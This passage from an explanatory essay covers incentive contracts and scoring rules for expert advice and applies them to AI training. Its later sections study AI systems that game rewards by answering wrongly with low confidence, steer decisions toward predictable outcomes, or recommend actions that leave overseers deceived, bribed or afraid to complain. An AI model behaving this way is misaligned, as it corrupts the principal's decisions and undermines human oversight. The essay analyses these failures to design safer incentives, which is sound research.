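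Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that these concerns do not arise if the principal can always opt out and get a utility of zero, whatever the evidence shows. An investor who can leave her money in the bank is roughly in this position. Their reply resolves the concern about withdrawal, since the expert can recommend the bank and expect to owe nothing. It is less convincing about debts, because an investment worth making on average can still lose money. A base fee of $200,000 would protect the firm's expert from debt as long as the project did not make a loss, but it is twice what his advice is worth.

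A half share is also a lot to pay. If advice adds $100 million to a company's profits, the expert gets $50 million, even if his research cost $100,000. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that the principal gives away a substantial fraction of the gain under their contracts, and take this as a reason to study more complicated schemes. The principal might ask several experts to reveal each other's costs, though Oesterheld and Conitzer remark that firms seldom ask this of the members of a team. They also say it is easy to construct priors under which some other contract beats the linear one, and they leave open how much a principal with a good prior could save. Their result is most useful to someone who has no idea what research costs, and most firms hiring a consultant have some idea.

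### What a little knowledge is worth

A principal who knows of one study the expert could do can choose a smaller share and still be sure of a certain profit. Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, studied a worker whose employer knows some of the things he can do but not others. The same reasoning applies to an expert. If a known study is worth *v* and costs *c*, he can clear *αv* − *c* by doing it, so whatever he does instead must pay him at least that. The principal gets (1 − *α*)/*α* times his pay, so she is sure of at least

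(1 − *α*)(*v* − *c*/*α*).

Her guarantee is largest when *α* is the square root of *c*/*v*. For a study worth $100,000 that costs $4,000, the best share is 20%, which guarantees her $64,000. A half share guarantees only $46,000. A 5% share would cover the cost of the study but guarantees just $19,000, because the expert would net only $1,000 from the study and might prefer a free one worth a little over $20,000, which would pay him slightly more.

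Carroll proved that, among all contracts that never pay less than zero, a linear contract always gives the employer the best guarantee. She knows only a lower limit on what the worker will earn, and tying her income to his in a fixed proportion is the most effective way to turn that into a lower limit on her own. In the case Oesterheld and Conitzer study, the principal knows of no useful study, so every contract would guarantee her a gain of zero, but she can still compare contracts by their regret.

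Sylvain Chassang had made the same calculation in 2013. According to Carroll's *Robust Incentives for Effort*, Chassang's objective was the worst-case ratio of the principal's profit to what she could attain if she knew the environment. Oesterheld and Conitzer's example of the study that costs 99 shows why a ratio needs further assumptions. Chassang assumed a known limit on the cost of information relative to its value, and showed how the principal can then adjust the share. Minimising regret can lead to linear pay in other settings too. Durandard and Ghersengorin (2024) consider a regulator who decides which contracts a firm may offer its workers, without knowing what the workers can do or what production costs the firm. The regulator minimises worst-case regret by setting a minimum piece rate.

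In *Robust incentives for information acquisition* (Carroll, 2019), the principal eventually learns the true state of the world, such as the level of demand for every product she could have made, so she can work out what each decision would have earned. The best contract asks the expert for two recommendations, one from all her options and one from a shorter list. She follows the first but pays him a fraction of what the second would have earned, plus an adjustment that depends on the state. The shorter list lets her lower the adjustments without his pay ever falling below zero. The expert therefore never goes into debt, but a firm that sees only how its chosen project turns out could not calculate his pay. *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States* (2025) examines cases where the state is only partly visible when payment is due, so pay can depend only on noisy signs of it, such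 as early sales after a product launch.

### Contracts based on forecasts

In much other work on costly information, the expert is paid for forecasting an event he cannot influence. The best contract there is often a bet. Suppose an event has an even chance, a study would move the expert's estimate to either 80% or 20%, and his pay must lie between 0 and 1. Under a bet that pays 1 for naming the right outcome and 0 otherwise, the study raises his expected pay from 0.5 to 0.8. Under a quadratic score, which pays 1 minus the squared error of his forecast, the study raises it from 0.75 to 0.84. He would therefore pay up to 0.3 for the study under the bet, but only 0.09 under the quadratic score.

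*Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Hartline, Li and colleagues, 2020) shows that a simple bet of this kind gives the strongest incentive when the forecast is a single number. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* extends the result to an expert who dislikes risk. In that model, the principal does not know the cost of the study either, but she knows what it could reveal and how risk-averse the expert is. The best bet's payments depend only on the event's prior probability and the expert's risk aversion. Neither result applies to a firm that follows its adviser's recommendation, because an adviser offered a bet on the project he chose would again have reason to choose a predictable one.

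Papireddygari and Waggoner (2022), in *Contracts with Information Acquisition, via Scoring Rules*, look for the cheapest way to get an expert to do a particular study when the principal knows its cost and every relevant probability. Their contracts respect limited liability and allow the expert to act on what he learns, like a marketing firm that surveys customers and then runs the campaign. The principal can pay far less than half when research is cheap, but she needs the information that Oesterheld and Conitzer assume she lacks. *Incentive contracts and strictly proper scoring rules* similarly concludes that a decision maker needs substantial knowledge of an expert's costs to get the right amount of research, and offers this as an argument for employing experts in-house instead of hiring consultants.

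A principal could also learn from experience. Siyu Chen and co-authors (2023) studied one who starts out knowing neither the costs nor the available information, and adjusts her scoring rule over repeated dealings with the expert. That could work for a company that commissions a sales forecast every week, but a firm that launches one product every few years would have very few chances to learn.

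## What the results imply for advice from AI systems

A developer who wants advice from an AI system faces a version of the firm's problem, with the system in place of the expert and training reward in place of pay. In reinforcement learning, the system attempts a task many times, and the developer gives each attempt a numerical reward and adjusts the system so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more common. Suppose the task is to recommend an action and forecast its result, and the developer sees only the result of the recommended action. Rewarding accurate forecasts alone may train the system to recommend the action whose result is easiest to predict, a problem that a decision scoring rule avoids.

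Reward, unlike pay, costs an AI developer nothing, so she can set it equal to her whole utility and still keep all of that utility. She does not need the half share, which was a compromise between motivating the expert and leaving something for the principal. If she subtracts the cost of the computing time the system uses, the system scores highest by doing the research whose value exceeds its cost by the most. The limits on what an expert will report still apply, because they do not depend on where the pay comes from. A single system that influences the choice has no strict incentive, in general, to report more than the best action and its expected utility.

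### Rewarding language models for honest confidence

Developers usually train language models on maths and factual questions by giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as a well-founded answer, and the model gains nothing by admitting doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence *q*, between 0 and 1, along with each answer. With *y* = 1 for a correct answer and *y* = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

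*y* − (*q* − *y*)².

They describe this as a reward for correctness combined with a Brier score. It is also a decision scoring rule. That comparison is not theirs, but it takes only a line of algebra. Since *y* is 0 or 1, *y*² equals *y*, and so

*y* − (*q* − *y*)² = 2*qy* − *q*² = 2 × (*qy* − *q*²/2).

This is twice the quadratic rule for selling shares at a rising price. The model's answer corresponds to the recommended project, and its confidence corresponds to the forecast.

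The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating the true probability, *p*, that it is correct. Without the reward for correctness, the model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence in it. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods, which rewarded calibration alone, could teach a model to give deliberately wrong answers for this reason. Similarly, an adviser may recommend a bad project because its failure is easy to predict.

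The log score would not work in place of the Brier score, because a deliberate mistake would bring a higher average reward than a real attempt unless the model was at least about 65% sure of its answer. The average reward for an honest answer would be *p* + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*), which is −0.19 when *p* is 0.5 and zero when the answer is certain to be wrong.

Damani and colleagues tested their reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They trained it on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. The table gives the results on HotpotQA and six other sets of questions. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its success rate, measured within groups of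 answers given with similar confidence.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a second model to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness minus squared error | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

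The new reward lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one percentage point and nearly eliminated the calibration error there. In a separate experiment on maths problems, it cut the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 and lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 72.7%. Most of the improvement came from the reward itself. Asking the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence reduced the error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34.

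A proper reward made the model report its confidence honestly on the kind of question it had practised, but only partly on other kinds. Its error on unfamiliar questions was still large, at 0.21, and it sometimes stated high confidence in several answers that could not all be true. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward and also has the model state its confidence in its reasoning. All these tasks come with an answer key, which a developer would not have for advice about a new product or a public policy.

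### Systems with a stake in the decision

The theorems identify the behaviour that scores best, but training may produce something else. A system trained only on past events, for example, may not learn to steer decisions, because its forecasts could not affect the past and so it never gained by steering. Hudson describes several ways it might start steering decisions anyway. It might choose its forecasts by searching for the highest expected score, or it might continue to pursue accuracy in new situations it can influence. Competition could also favour developers whose systems happen to make the world more predictable.

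Training might also give a system aims of its own. The standard model rules this out by assuming that the expert cares only about his pay. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) drops that assumption. In its example, a mayor deciding whether to hold a ceremony in the park or rent a banquet hall consults a weather forecaster who is related to the hall's owner.

Suppose the mayor will rent the hall if the chance of rain is above 40%, and the forecaster believes it is 30%. She pays him $1,000 minus $1,000 times the squared error of his forecast. If he reports just over 40%, he loses about $10 in expected pay, but the rental is worth $300 to him. Boutilier's compensation rule pays the expert a proper score minus whatever he gains from the decision. Here, the mayor deducts $300 whenever she rents the hall, which cancels the forecaster's private gain and leaves him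 with an ordinary proper score. Boutilier proved that every rule that makes honesty optimal for such an expert has this form.

The mayor therefore has to know how much the forecaster would gain from each possible decision under each outcome, in the same units as his pay. If she knows each amount only to within a range of width *δ*, he can gain up to 2*δ* by lying, or up to *δ* if she always deducts the lower end of the range. For example, if she knows that the rental is worth between $200 and $300 to him and deducts $200, he could still gain up to $100. She can limit the size of his lies by making the score worth more money. If she multiplied the squared error by $100,000, he would shift his forecast by at most about three percentage points. A lie of that size changes her decision only when the true chance is close to 40%, where she is nearly indifferent between her options.

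The mayor learns whether it rained no matter where she holds the ceremony, so Boutilier's model leaves out the problem of untested actions. But the same deduction would work with a decision scoring rule if the firm knew its adviser's interests. If it didn't, a larger share of the profit would limit the harm. An adviser with a private stake of $10,000 and a 1% share would sacrifice up to $1 million of the firm's profit to get the decision he prefers. With a 50% share, he would sacrifice at most $20,000.

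Nobody can yet reliably list what an AI system would gain from each decision. A developer could make the reward very large, but this helps only if the system weighs reward against its other aims at some fixed rate. In most applications, the reward also stops when training ends.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) instead propose training a system that has no stake in the outcome. It would learn to estimate probabilities from a fixed body of data, and the effects of its predictions would never influence its training. They prove that this process is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor under certain assumptions, one of which is that dangerous predictors are rare among those that training could produce. The proposal also depends on a method for separating facts from mere claims in the training text. They give requirements for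 this method but no finished algorithm.

This approach conflicts with paying by results. A decision scoring rule gives the expert a stake in the outcome through a share of the principal's utility, but Bengio and colleagues exclude any reward that would make a system prefer some future states of the world to others. The principal could ask a working predictor about every action and choose for herself, but she would have no incentive scheme to fall back on if the predictor failed.

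### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can also affect the event it predicts, even if nobody asked for a recommendation. Researchers call this performative prediction. For example, a forecast of high inflation can lead people to spend sooner, which raises prices. Hudson describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is over 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. Any forecast over 70% lowers the risk to 20%, and any other forecast leaves it at 90%, so no forecast can be accurate. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is exactly 70%, which is 20 points too low and leaves these patients without the care that would save most of them.

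A forecast is a fixed point if it still matches the expert's beliefs after he announces it. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that the report with the highest expected score is generally not a fixed point, even when one exists. In the paper's simulations, the error was often more than 5 to 10%. If an event has two outcomes and the forecast's influence is limited, the principal can choose a scoring rule that brings the highest-scoring report as close as she likes to a fixed point, but she can't do this for events with more than two outcomes. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) uses a set of probabilities as the forecast instead of a single number.

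The intensive care unit could instead ask for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without. These conditional predictions no longer affect the events they describe, but they bring back the problem of untested actions. The forecaster can honestly report a 90% risk without extra care and falsely claim that the risk with it would be even higher. The unit then withholds the care and never tests the false claim. The forecaster's expected squared error is 0.09, whereas honest forecasts would have led the unit to give the care, resulting in a 20% risk and an expected squared error of 0.16.

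Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, suggest removing the reward for predictability. If the true probability is *p* and the forecast is *f*, the expected squared error is (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The second term depends only on how unpredictable the event is. A principal who sees several results for each action can estimate that term and subtract it. The forecaster then gains nothing by steering her towards predictable actions, or towards good ones. This method could work for a hospital with many similar patients, but not for a firm that launches a product once.

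### Two forecasters in competition

Hudson's joint scoring rules, which make two forecasters compete, work for a single decision. The principal believes the more favourable forecast of each action and takes the action that looks best. Each forecaster's score is his own proper score for that action minus his rival's, so neither gains an advantage from a predictable action.

In the two-project example, suppose both forecasters say project 1 has a 0.2 chance of success when the true chance is 0.5. The firm picks project 2, and if both describe that project honestly, each scores zero. If one forecaster instead reports 0.5 for project 1, the firm believes him and builds it. His expected log score is −0.693 and his rival's is −0.916, so he expects to win by 0.223.

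The proof generalises this. An honest forecaster never expects to do worse than his rival, so each can secure an expected score of at least zero by being honest. The scores always add up to zero, so in equilibrium each expects exactly zero.

- Suppose the forecasts make some action look better than the best action really is. The principal takes an overstated action. At least one forecaster can describe it honestly without changing her choice, because she still believes the rosier forecast. He then expects to beat his rival, which contradicts the equilibrium.
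- Suppose instead that one forecaster understates the best action. His rival can describe it honestly. Since no other action looks better, the principal takes it, and the rival expects to win. This is again a contradiction.

The principal therefore takes the best action and gets an honest forecast of its full range of outcomes. Forecasts for the other actions may be inaccurate, but only up to a point, because a rival could exploit a very inaccurate one by making that action look attractive and forecasting it better. If she is willing to choose at random among the actions she finds acceptable, she gets honest forecasts for all of them without risking a disastrous action. She can also search a long list of actions by comparing one half with the other and repeating this on the better half, which takes about 20 comparisons for a million actions.

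Hudson also proves that a symmetric rule works for all possible preferences of the principal only if each forecaster's score is a proper score minus the average of his rivals' scores, apart from a term he cannot influence. Hudson concludes that developers are unlikely to create these incentives by accident.

However, the forecasters must all have the same information. Suppose one knows nothing and gives both projects a 50% chance. His log score is −0.693 whatever happens, so subtracting it no longer offsets the advantage of a predictable project. Suppose also that the firm averages the two forecasts, which Hudson shows is also a sound rule when both forecasters are equally informed. The informed forecaster can then report 0.2 for project 1 and 0.25 for project 2. The averages are 0.35 and 0.375, so the firm picks project 2, and the informed forecaster expects to gain 0.131 instead of zero.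 A developer could reduce this problem by making two copies of one system compete.

Hudson tried this in a small simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities. A simulated principal usually chose actions with high expected utility, and the training deliberately rewarded the forecasting model for improving its score by changing her choice. Hudson compared ordinary training with two forms of competition, one in which the model competed against an identical copy and another in which random deletions inside the model's network made the two copies' forecasts differ slightly.

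With ordinary training, the model became the most accurate about the actions the principal chose, but its accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply. Her utility levelled off early. Under both forms of competition, accuracy across all actions and her utility kept improving. In a second experiment, Hudson started with a model that had already learned to steer. Competition between slightly different copies removed the steering faster and more fully than ending the reward for it. The simulation confirms that the mechanism works when the copies know nearly the same things, but it provides little evidence about large systems with different knowledge.

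### Rating one outcome or comparing whole forecasts

Hudson and Oesterheld debated in 2023 whether competition improves on paying an expert by results. Hudson objected that paying by utility requires the principal to specify her utility function, and that if she could do that, she could train a system to maximise it. Oesterheld replied that she only has to rate the outcome that occurs, after it has occurred, and never needs to write the function down. She can also ask for a full forecast of each action's outcome, choose for herself, and then score the expected utility implied by the forecast for the action she took.

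Hudson thought it safer for people to choose after seeing the full range of possible outcomes. Oesterheld pointed out that both methods allow this, and doubted that it is safer. A realistic forecast covers an enormous number of possible outcomes, and people make systematic mistakes about risk. A system that gains from being chosen also has an incentive to find actions whose forecasts look good to people. He expects people to judge one actual outcome much better than a whole distribution. Oesterheld's argument seems strong when people can inspect the outcome soon afterwards, but weaker when a decision's harm takes decades to appear.

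Oesterheld also proposed using two systems, one to recommend and one to forecast, which need not have the same information. A single system can do both if the principal knows that the expected utilities of any two actions differ by more than some minimum amount. Boeken and colleagues prove that she can then give the system a reward equal to her utility plus a proper score scaled to stay within that minimum. The score is too small to change the recommendation, but it makes an honest forecast strictly best.

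Oesterheld conceded that Hudson's method, which uses competing forecasters, works for a wider range of preferences than his own. It requires only that the principal can rank the forecasts, so she could refuse any action with more than a 1% chance of disaster, however good its average result. Oesterheld's method assumes that she maximises expected utility. He did not consider this difference very important, because he finds expected utility the most plausible goal.

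His replies leave another objection unanswered. Hudson notes that an outcome can change what the principal wants or her ability to report it. A system rewarded according to her rating could therefore gain by recommending an action that leaves her deceived, bribed or afraid to complain. Competing forecasters are scored on what happened, not on what she thinks of it, so they have less to gain from influencing her opinion. But a forecaster that could also act on the world could gain by causing an event that its rival had called unlikely.
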